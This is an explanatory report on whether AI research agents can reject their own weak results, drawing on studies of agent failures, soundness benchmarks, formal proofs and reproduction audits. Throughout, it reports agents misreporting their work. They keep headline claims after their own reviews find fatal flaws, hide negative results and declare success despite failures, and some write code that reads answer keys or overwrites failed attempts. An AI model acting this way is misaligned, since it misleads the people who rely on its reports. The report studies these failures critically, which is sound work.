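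To limit the problem, they worked with people who held other views, published the reviews and recorded predictions in advance. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance. Some coauthors still disagree with the explanation that the agents lacked creativity and think the agents became locked into an early belief.

A weak harness could also explain some of the failures, so the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found and used a real dataset with a shift in it, a clear improvement on the mostly artificial shifts in the first run. But it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It again produced a negative result from experiments that were too small. This makes it less likely that a fault specific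 to OpenClaw caused the failures, although the team spent less effort tuning the second harness.

Grading at this depth is hard to scale. Each evaluation requires an unpublished paper, authors willing to spend days on a review, and people to read the logs. Reading the logs took more than a hundred hours for this study. AI as Normal Technology plans further rounds with newer models and wants people who disagree with the team to join as "adversarial collaborators".

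### What partial scores show about newer models

There are too few shadow evaluations to measure a trend, and the strict scores in *Into the Unknown* are almost all zero. The share of criteria that each agent left unmet is more useful. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of unmet integrity criteria fell from 11 to 2 percent, and that of other unmet criteria from 25 to 16 percent. Both models ran in the same harness, so the difference probably comes from the model.

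Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 met more of the scientists' criteria than Opus 4.8 (67 against 60 percent) but slightly fewer of the integrity criteria (60 against 65 percent). Opus 5.5 met 80 percent of the scientists' criteria and 90 percent of the integrity criteria. With only 15 papers per model, the small drop in integrity may be noise, but it suggests that a model can get better at research without reporting it more accurately. The rise to 90 percent may overstate the improvement in reporting, since an automatic check could trace only 14 percent of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers to the right result.

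These percentages give the same weight to easy and hard criteria. Readable figures count as much as a method that works on a new metal, so an agent can raise its score substantially through easy improvements such as clearer figures. On the separate gates, GPT-6 Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were larger for completeness. At the 90 percent level, the number of papers that passed for completeness rose from one to eight, while the number that passed on the scientists' conditions for success rose from three to four.

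## Whether agents reject their own weak results

An agent is the first reviewer of its own work, and often the only one with the complete record. *Into the Unknown* reports that agents usually checked their own work too leniently. In the shadow evaluations, agents responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

To reject a weak result, an agent must notice a problem, judge how serious it is, and act on that judgment. In the urgent-message study, the agent would have to notice that 90.3 percent was the best of twenty runs, work out that most of the gain came from luck, and then drop the claim or repeat the comparison fairly.

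### Failures in 800 research runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) examines where this process breaks down. It uses AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks built from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task describes the earlier research and an unresolved problem but withholds the source paper's findings. Thirty tasks supply a metric to improve, while the other 70 give the agent no measure of its progress. Eight agents, each pairing a model with a harness, attempted every task once. They had to take each task from planning to a written report and then review the report themselves.

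Experts read complete runs and sorted the faults into 45 failure patterns. An AI judge then searched all 800 runs for those patterns and recorded 12,712 cases, almost 16 different patterns per run. Engineering faults such as crashes and broken commands made up only 7.9 percent of the cases.

In the most common pattern, which appeared in 660 runs (82.5 percent), the agent found a severe flaw during its own review but delivered the conclusion unchanged. In 502 runs, the agent's final check missed a fatal error. Many runs contained both failures.

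The judge recorded only failures, so the 82.5 percent leaves out flaws that agents found and fixed and does not measure the share of flaws they ignored. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in this group of patterns, because it is harder to decide whether an agent reasoned poorly than whether a file contradicts a report.

### Noticing a problem

Agents often miss errors that a simple comparison would reveal. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated zinc levels in healthy and cancerous cells. Its report gave the normal level as 10 to 100 picomolar, but its simulated healthy cell had only 0.46 picomolar. The agent reported that cancer raised the level 640-fold and 1,300-fold, but relative to the normal range it had cited, the rise would be 60-fold at most.

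Other agents designed tests that could not reveal a problem. GLM-5.2 set out to show that research combining three technologies was still an emerging field. It would reject this claim only if, among other conditions, more than half of the papers it had collected combined all three. Its search terms made such papers rare, at about 0.67 percent of the collection, so the test failed Popper's standard that a claim must risk being refuted. The judge found unfalsifiable hypotheses like this in 44.6 percent of runs. In 69 percent, it found circular checks or shortcuts, such as testing a model on data that the agent's own program had generated.

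An agent can also miss a failure because it reads a summary instead of the evidence. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments and evaluated the results, and Claude models wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper on why one method of detecting attacks on a model's safeguards fails, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper.

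The agents repeatedly declared success despite clear failures. The researchers traced this to the evaluation stage, where the agent relied on reports from the coding stage instead of examining the raw logs. Even in the successful project, the system did not flag degenerate output until a person intervened. The paper-writing agent also described its work as "the first ever paper" in a field, regardless of the results. The researchers suspect that training models to please people makes them optimistic, but they didn't test this. Their evidence comes from four projects with 2025 models, so it shows how the failure happens but can't establish how often it occurs.

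Outside judges also miss more when they read only an account of the work. Fei and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 50 runs. One judge, Claude Opus 5, read the transcript in a single pass. The other could open the code, data and logs and execute code. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

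A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge with only the transcript reached 0.53, and the judge with the files reached 0.75. The judge with the files also found 81 percent of the failures that the experts marked, compared with 64 percent for the other judge.

The files may not explain the whole improvement, because the second judge also had a detailed rubric, rules based on earlier mistakes, and a program that sent weak analyses back for another attempt. Its accuracy on the 50 runs also may not carry over to all 800. The published figures imply that it found about 10 patterns per run in the sample, close to the experts' count, but it recorded almost 16 per run overall. Unless the sample had better runs, the judge was stricter on the other runs, and the rates for the full set are too high.

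### Judging how serious it is

An agent that sees a problem may still underestimate it, like the system that carried on with a baseline 95 percent below established benchmarks.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested how well models judge research ideas before any experiment is run, when rejecting an idea wastes the least work. They started with 35,209 ICLR submissions and kept papers whose reviewers were confident and largely agreed about soundness. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound by the reviewers' scores.

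Twelve models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict prompt to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong.

| Model | Sound approved, standard prompt | Unsound approved, standard prompt | Sound approved, strict prompt | Unsound approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
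| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% | 74.0% | 35.9% | 10.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 91.8% | 74.0% | 36.2% | 19.9% |

With the standard prompt, an average approval multiplied the odds that a proposal was sound by only 1.24. The strict prompt raised this to 1.82, but it also led the models to reject nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve models with the standard prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one.

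The conference reviewers had read complete papers, so some flaws may not have been visible in the proposals. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 proposals from the plan alone. With the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

Judged by the conference reviewers' scores, 119 of the proposals were sound and 208 were unsound. The experts approved 69 of the sound proposals (58 percent) and 17 of the unsound ones (8 percent), while GPT-5.4 approved 56 percent of the sound proposals and 27 percent of the unsound ones. GPT-5.4 therefore rejected about as many sound proposals as the experts did but approved more than three times as many unsound ones. Only one expert judged each proposal, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

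Models recognise gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that plainly did not test the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 to 1 percent. But models struggle with the subtler flaws of real submissions. Even a system that searched the literature approved 66 percent of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

All the proposals came from human researchers, so the benchmark doesn't show whether models are more lenient with their own ideas. Newer models may also be too strict. In Guo's tests of paper review, a later version of Claude accepted far fewer papers than Opus 4.6.

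### Acting on the judgment

An agent can recognize that a result is weak and still report it as a finding. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, an agent forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems reported that a simple, interpretable model had 22.4 percent less error than a neural network. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained only 7.6 percent of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60 percent is typical.

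In its own review, the agent wrote that the baseline was almost certainly broken and the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent figure. Retraining the network or comparing the simple model with a basic forecast would have taken very little work.

Another agent had to estimate hidden parameters in six physics problems, and its result was the average score across them. It correctly identified that one problem, with a score of −12.1, was pulling the average down. After one failed attempt to improve that score, it returned to a problem where it had already beaten the published method and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This moved the average from −2.03 to −1.96. Bringing the −12.1 score halfway to zero would have raised the average by about one point.

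Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning the ability to check results against the evidence, revise those that fail, and question whether the process that produced them was sound. They attribute this to the models rather than the harnesses, because the same patterns recurred in all eight agents.

Their design only weakly supports this. Six of the models ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in a different harness. No model ran in two harnesses, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. No harness required agents to revise their reports in response to their own reviews. Fei and colleagues suggest that a system could refuse to release a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they did not test whether a better harness would close the gap. The fixed limits on time and computing may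 also have discouraged agents from repeating experiments.

A harness can detect a conflict between an agent's review and its abstract. But if the agent never considers a rival explanation, the files contain nothing the harness can compare with the explanation the agent chose.

In the four attempts at autonomous research, people made most of the decisions to reject weak results. The system included an agent to decide what to revise after a failed experiment, but this agent seldom ran because the researchers usually ended such experiments themselves.

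### Rules the agent cannot skip

A harness can use rules written in ordinary code to force an agent to act. *OmniScientist* does this at three points in a project. Before any experiment, the agent must propose at least five ideas, search the literature at least three times and state what would prove its hypothesis wrong. If the agent calls an idea the "first" of its kind, the software replaces this with a statement that the idea appears under-explored.

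After the experiment, the software rejects the result if no script ran successfully, if the agent never loaded the dataset, or if any reported number is missing from the programs' printed output. The headline must come from an analysis that the data supported. Before the paper is final, another check compares its claims with the experimental record.

The software also counts the analyses that the agent decided not to present as findings, so the agent can't make a result significant by hiding other tests. Suppose an agent runs ten tests and wants to report two of them. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. If only the two reported tests counted, the threshold would be 0.025, and a result with a p-value of 0.01 would pass. Because all ten count, the threshold is 0.005, and the same result fails.

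These rules address selective reporting, which is common. The judge in Fei and colleagues' study found exaggerated findings and hidden negative results in 78 percent of runs. But even a count of the software's rejections would not show how many sound results the rules blocked or how many unsound ones they let through.

The rule that every number must appear in real output would certainly miss some unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a similar search of agents' files accepted nearly all unsupported numbers. *OmniScientist* searches only printed output, which should produce fewer accidental matches, but it would still accept a baseline's score that the agent reported as the new method's.

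The urgent-message study would also pass. Its 90.3 percent came from a real run on the real dataset. The correction for repeated tests applies only when a result includes at least two p-values, so an agent that picks its luckiest run by accuracy never triggers it.

If an experiment finds nothing, the software also sends the agent back for a new idea, up to twice. If the count of tests restarted with each idea, and each idea had a 5 percent chance of producing an unsound claim that passed, three ideas would have about a 14 percent chance of producing at least one. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the main model, all 36 datasets eventually yielded a paper, though not every paper claimed success. Of 13 runs that *OmniScientist* lists in detail, seven supported the hypothesis, five gave mixed results and one refuted it.

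Two AI judges gave 30 of the 36 papers at least 7 out of 10 for factual accuracy. One paper, on images of nanomaterials, received a 1, the lowest possible score. Both judges were small, cheap models, so the scores are rough, but they don't suggest that traceable numbers guarantee an accurate paper.

### Agents that corrected themselves

*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, provides more favourable evidence. According to Torres's summary in *No. 036* (2026), 936 agents in 35 human-operated labs produced 936 studies over twelve weeks and discussed them in chat rooms they had created. Most experiments used fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

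*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first lab publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all, often within hours of posting a headline result. This shows that agents can complete all three steps without a person prompting each correction. The counts don't show what share of faulty claims agents correct, because nobody knows how many other claims needed correcting.

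Incentives may have helped. Agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Only 22.6 percent of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

In the final week, one lab founded a journal with an agent as editor. When its reviewers stopped because the account had run out of credit, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Within two minutes of the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

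The journal's ordinary reviewers, which saw only text, did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. If an objection counts as a rejection, 31 percent of the faulty drafts and 38 percent of the corrected ones passed, so passing was almost no indication of quality. An agent that discloses a weakness might do no better with such reviewers than one that hides it.

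Running code also showed that reviewers judge the seriousness of problems poorly. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An agent that fixed only the major problems would therefore have left those 24 in place.

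Agents also drew the wrong conclusions from negative results. In 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, agents treated this as proof that no effect existed. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so many of these claims were unsupported. In one case, an agent plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service and presented them as a collapse in a model's ability to improve itself.

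Agents can also be cautious because they attempt little. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer new concepts. Maier reports that in continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, only 11 percent of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76 percent of human papers at major conferences. In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and offered no solution.

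The rigour finding comes from a comparison of 202 agent papers with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models, which saw only the text, scored the agent papers 2.08 points higher on a 10-point scale for how well their claims matched their evidence. Elsewhere in the study, every text-only judge the researchers tested failed a simple check with scrambled papers.

The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first lab, which ran a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 labs did not differ significantly from the human ones. The labs may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that the workflow around a model affects how well it checks its own claims, a possibility Fei and colleagues did not test.

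## Which stage limits progress in different fields

If an agent cannot reliably reject its own weak results, people, laboratories or other software have to do it. How much this slows research depends on how fast they can work. The bottleneck is the stage that, if sped up, would most increase the number of credible results. A credible result is a sound claim that has passed a check strict enough for others to rely on it.

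### A lab with more candidates than checks

Suppose a lab's agents produce 100 findings a week, ten of them sound, and its experts have time to check ten. The experts use the fresh-data check, which passes 80 percent of sound findings and 5 percent of unsound ones. If they choose findings at random, they will check an average of one sound finding a week, and accept 0.8 sound findings and 0.45 unsound ones. The other 90 findings join a queue that grows to 4,680 after a year.

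With N candidates and C checks a week, the number of sound claims accepted is

a · p · min(N, C)

Here p is the share of candidates that are sound, a is the share of sound claims that pass, and min(N, C) is the smaller of N and C.

| Change | Sound claims accepted per week | Unsound claims accepted per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Agents finish 200 candidates | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Experts check 20 candidates | 1.6 | 0.90 |
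| 20 percent of candidates are sound | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| An AI screen that passes 80 percent of sound and 20 percent of unsound candidates picks what the experts see | 2.5 | 0.35 |

Validation limits this lab's output, because doubling the number of checks doubles the output, while faster agents only lengthen the queue of results waiting to be checked. But better ideas would help just as much as more checks, and fewer false claims would get through, so the agents' poor choice of questions also limits the lab.

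The AI screen helps most because 31 percent of what the experts see is then sound, up from 10 percent. But the gain depends on how well the screen separates sound work from unsound work. With the rates measured for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which favoured 76 percent of accepted papers and 52 percent of rejected ones, the output would rise only from 0.8 to 1.1.

If most runs crashed and the agents finished only five candidates a week, the experts would have time to spare and execution would become the bottleneck. But runs that fail without crashing reach the experts as unsound candidates and use up checks.

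Replacing the experts with a faster but weaker check doesn't solve the problem. For example, accepting every candidate whose code finished running would clear the queue, but nobody could rely on the results without checking them again.

### What can reject a claim

Ding and colleagues rank the signals that can verify a claim in eight tiers. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, are in the first tier, followed by executable tests in the second and physical measurements in the third. Human judgment, weak signals and a model's own opinion are in the bottom three.

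| What does the rejecting | Where it works | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Mathematics written in a formal language | A correct proof of a different statement |
| Executable test | Algorithms, optimisation, much of machine learning | Faults the test doesn't cover, leaked answers |
| Laboratory measurement | Chemistry, materials science, biology | A real measurement that someone has misread |
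| Human judgment | Any field, especially for importance and interpretation | Faults that a reader cannot see or has no time to look for |
| A model's opinion | Any field | Persuasive writing, errors the model shares with the agent |

Several well-known AI discoveries came from systems that used the stronger checks. FunSearch, which looks for new mathematical constructions, runs every program its language model proposes and scores the output. AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts only algebraically valid solutions. By contrast, the ChemCrow paper, which describes a chemistry agent, reports that GPT-4 as an evaluator could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones.

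The checks are ordered by how much a pass can be trusted, regardless of how long they take. A proof checker is reliable and fast, a model's opinion is fast but unreliable, and a cell experiment can be reliable but take weeks. A field can therefore have a good way to reject false claims and still lack validation capacity because each check is slow.

Most fields combine several checks. In machine learning, researchers may be able to check a paper's accuracy figure by running code but have only human judgment to assess its explanation of why the method works. A drug study needs laboratory measurements to establish an effect and human judgment to decide whether it matters to patients.

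### Mathematics after 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has had the largest test so far of what happens when machines produce results faster than people can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. The company withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two needed.

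The company revised another 14 manuscripts that day and made further fixes later in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Three withdrawals in 722 is a rate of 0.4 percent, but this is only a minimum rate of serious errors because it covers a single day.

About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog.

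To use Lean, an author or an AI model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Lean's creator points out in *Lean* that anyone can also export the proof and check it independently (de Moura, 2026). A wrong sign would make a step fail, and the kernel would reject the proof. When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved, and nobody has to referee the argument.

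Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem stated in the paper. Suppose a paper's theorem is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its Lean code covers only even numbers up to a million. Even if the code is correct, the theorem still lacks a formal proof.

This kind of gap is fairly common in OpenAI's release. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13 percent) had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in algebra since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but different result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem.

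A later OpenAI manuscript has a narrower gap between its theorem and the Lean version. It determines the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with matrix size, to be exactly 9/4. Torres notes that the theorem covers calculations that use division, while the Lean version covers only those without it. The gap is probably easy to bridge, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove division from such calculations with little extra computation, but someone still had to compare the two statements to notice the gap.

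Comparing statements is much less work than refereeing proofs, because the reader has to understand the theorem and its definitions, which may fill a page, rather than follow an argument that may run to a hundred pages. Xena describes tests for AI-written Lean code and notes that nobody has yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's release.

The remaining 55 percent of the manuscripts, roughly 400, need either human referees or new Lean code. If one referee spent a week on each, the work would take almost eight years. AI has made writing the Lean code far more practical. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) provides instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model verify their own papers in Lean. This addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", which exists because no mathematician can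 personally check every result.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven experts on formal proof agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that a badly organised rush to formalise everything would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

For theorems with a matching formal statement, understanding has replaced validation as the limit on progress. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, exists only in Lean. Torres describes a project in which mathematicians plan to simplify the proof, write a version that people can read, and study the new mathematics in it.

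OpenAI's manuscripts have a similar problem. According to a comment quoted by theHigherGeometer, most of them, and possibly all, are hard to read even for experts. One reader asked Claude to rewrite one of the papers and got a clearer version, so AI may speed up this stage too. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

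Whether this work counts as part of validation depends partly on how validation is defined. A checked theorem that nobody understands is credible in the sense used here, because other proofs can safely build on it. But mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, because the reason often suggests what to prove next.

### Laboratories and the A-Lab dispute

In the laboratory sciences, a claim has to hold up when tested on physical materials. This is a demanding test, but the measurements still need interpretation, and an automated lab can misinterpret them.

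A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds. In 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they presented the compounds as new. Software identified each product by comparing its X-ray pattern with the pattern expected for the target.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray evidence and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They argued that the product in about two thirds of the claimed successes was probably a known compound with a disordered structure. The predictions had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in the disordered version different elements share positions at random. The two structures can produce similar X-ray patterns,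 so a match with the target does not rule out the known compound.

The objection concerned what the robots had made, not whether they had made anything. Ding and colleagues conclude from the episode that success depends on trustworthy characterisation, which means establishing what a sample is. Automating this step allowed A-Lab to check every product without waiting for a crystallographer, but also let false claims through. In terms of the formula, the lab had increased C by using a check with a high false acceptance rate.

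A-Lab is one system from 2023, and better analysis software could reduce such errors. The case still matters for current proposals to speed up validation with robots, because the number of samples a robot can measure is a poor predictor of how many claims the lab can settle.

### The case that validation sets the pace

The best-known statement of the case is Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. It draws on Popper's description of science as conjectures and refutations, and argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and relatively easy to produce, while refutations remain "physical and institutional" and are therefore slow and expensive.

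In biology, an agent can propose a gene that might reverse the ageing of cells, but someone has to grow the cells and test it. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, and more hypotheses will lengthen the queue. Likewise, in materials science, Google DeepMind's search agent AlphaEvolve can rank candidate catalysts by a computed score, but a chemist still has to make and measure the best ones.

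Automated labs can help, but they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage. They also can't make cell lines grow or chemical reactions finish any faster. Google DeepMind therefore wants governments to invest in automated labs and to open public facilities to researchers who need to test computational predictions.

The essay treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions because a computer can do the checking. Thang Luong, who led work on a Google DeepMind proof-writing agent, still predicted "proof indigestion" in these fields, as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. OpenAI's release three months later confirmed his prediction.

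The essay explains clearly why physical experiments could hold research back, but it does not measure how long each stage takes or how many good hypotheses are waiting to be tested. Google DeepMind develops research agents and asks governments to pay for scientists' access to them, so it has a commercial interest in part of the essay's advice.

Its two main examples don't fit the argument neatly. In one, the microbiologist José Penadés gave an agent called Co-Scientist a problem that his team had spent most of a decade on. Within two days, it ranked the team's unpublished explanation first out of five. Penadés thought that having the idea at the start would have saved years. If so, much of the delay came from finding the right hypothesis. His team had already done the experiments that showed the agent was right.

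In the other example, Gary Peltz at Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He chose two and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This looks like a rise in p, the share of candidates that are sound, which makes each laboratory test more productive. But five drugs are too few to establish that, because if the two successes were distributed at random among the five, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30 percent of the time.

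Both examples are compatible with a shortage of validation, since better hypotheses are most valuable when tests are scarce. They also suggest that a biology lab that cannot run more experiments could still gain a lot from better ideas.

### The case that execution still limits research

An agent that cannot carry out an experiment has no results to validate. The most detailed recent evidence on this comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which measures how well agents handle tasks that the company's own researchers delegate to them.

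The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents succeeded without help 46 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the gain may come from better choices of task.

On these figures, agents still fail at more than half of the longer tasks, so execution has a lot of room to improve. The failures also give researchers more to check. If an agent doesn't recognise when it has failed, a researcher who delegates 100 two-to-four-hour tasks has to find out which 54 went wrong.

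*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage when a finished model serves users. Monitoring a run is a form of checking, so agents were better at this kind of check than at complex inference coding. But this check is narrow, and noticing that training has stalled is easier than noticing that a comparison is unfair.

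OpenAI's researchers clearly value the work agents can execute. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But that answer compares having agents with having none. A team without agents may be limited by how much work it can execute and then, once it has them, by how many people it has to check the output. Which stage is the bottleneck depends on how much the next improvement to each would add, which the survey did not measure.

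The pace of AI development is a stronger argument against a general validation bottleneck. If checking limited progress in every field, faster agents would not speed it up. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI help probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment.

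Clearly defined tasks are the ones a program can grade, so the acceleration appeared where validation is easy. This fits the idea that execution limits such work, but it does not show how much agents speed up research that has no clear measure of success.

By contrast, agents in FIRE-Bench and PaperBenchX, which are benchmarks on scientific papers, did worse at planning, drawing conclusions or validating results than at running the work. The disagreement with OpenAI's results may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who have already decided what to do and will judge the result, while the benchmarks leave more of those decisions to the agent.

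### The case that judgment limits research

More checks help little if the agents investigate the wrong questions. If all 100 candidates in the example were variations on one bad idea, a single well-designed experiment could reject them together, and extra checking capacity would find nothing. The formula also counts every sound result equally, so a lab could raise its output by choosing easy questions.

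OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

Agents in the shadow evaluations, which were also in AI research, showed the same weakness when they dropped good hypotheses after small, unconvincing tests. Ding and colleagues cite a broader critique that agents choose problems in a biased way, lack the practical knowledge scientists acquire in the lab, and produce less diverse ideas because their models are trained on people's preferences.

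Judgment and validation are hard to separate in such cases. Dropping a hypothesis after a weak test is both a poor decision about what to pursue and a false rejection. An agent that better understood what its evidence can support would improve at both judgment and validation. The distinction matters more for spending, because a lab that needs better questions should hire different people from one that needs more microscopes.

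In formalised mathematics, judgment is the stage most likely to limit progress. Proof checkers don't rank theorems by importance, and a computer could generate correct but pointless ones indefinitely. Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

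### The case that AI makes checking cheaper

The example lab had a fixed number of experts. If agents can take over some of the checking, C rises along with N, and the queue may never build up. The largest trials of this idea are in machine learning, because agents can download a paper's code and run it.

In July 2026, a US company that audits research had agents try to reproduce all 168 papers selected for talks at that year's ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The Chinese news article *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that 92 of the papers had at least five claims the agents could check. The agents reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 of those papers and more than 80 percent in only eight.

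Some faults in a paper would be very hard to spot from the manuscript alone. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31 percent trained, about eight times as many. Another presented a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code contains no such model.

Calling the 58 papers at or below 40 percent impossible to reproduce goes too far. Some failed because files were missing or software had changed, and four relied on models that are no longer available, so their claims may still be true. As a test of soundness, the audit therefore has a high false rejection rate, though the exact rate is unknown.

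A public effort covered far more papers. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to pick a paper from the same conference, use a coding agent to try to reproduce it, and publish a log of the experiments, simplifications and failures. An automated judge checked each log. The organisers offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined and asked for it, up to $15,000 in total.

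According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and a full reproduction in 12 percent (266 papers). It also found that attempts had contradicted or disputed at least one claim in 23 percent of the papers.

No conference could have persuaded human reviewers to attempt this. The agents removed much of the work of running experiments, but someone now has to determine whether the paper or the agent was wrong for about 510 of the 2,226 papers (23 percent). Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, about 11 percent of the total. The rate was higher among papers with more than one attempt, since only those could show a conflict. Missing files and scaled-down tests added to the uncertainty.

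Agents can also look for errors without running anything. A checker built on GPT-5 searched papers from leading AI conferences and journals for objective mistakes only, such as wrong equations. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. About 83 percent of its flags were correct, and it missed around 40 percent of the real errors. If those rates hold across all the papers, the average paper contains about 3.9 errors that the checker found and another 2.6 that it missed. Most such errors don't affect a paper's conclusions, but about 31 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 24 percent of the ICLR papers had at least one that might.

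Other fields have smaller examples. In chemistry, a researcher named Pios found that an AI-predicted boiling point disagreed with a 75-year-old database. Pios checked the original literature and found that the prediction was right. In political science, Torres describes Carlisle Rainey's argument that researchers should at least use coding agents to look for errors. In one of Rainey's examples, someone had entered a variance of 2 in a statistical model where the software expected a standard deviation, a mistake that human reviewers routinely miss. Kohler and colleagues showed that agents can rebuild many social-science analyses from the original data and a description of the methods.

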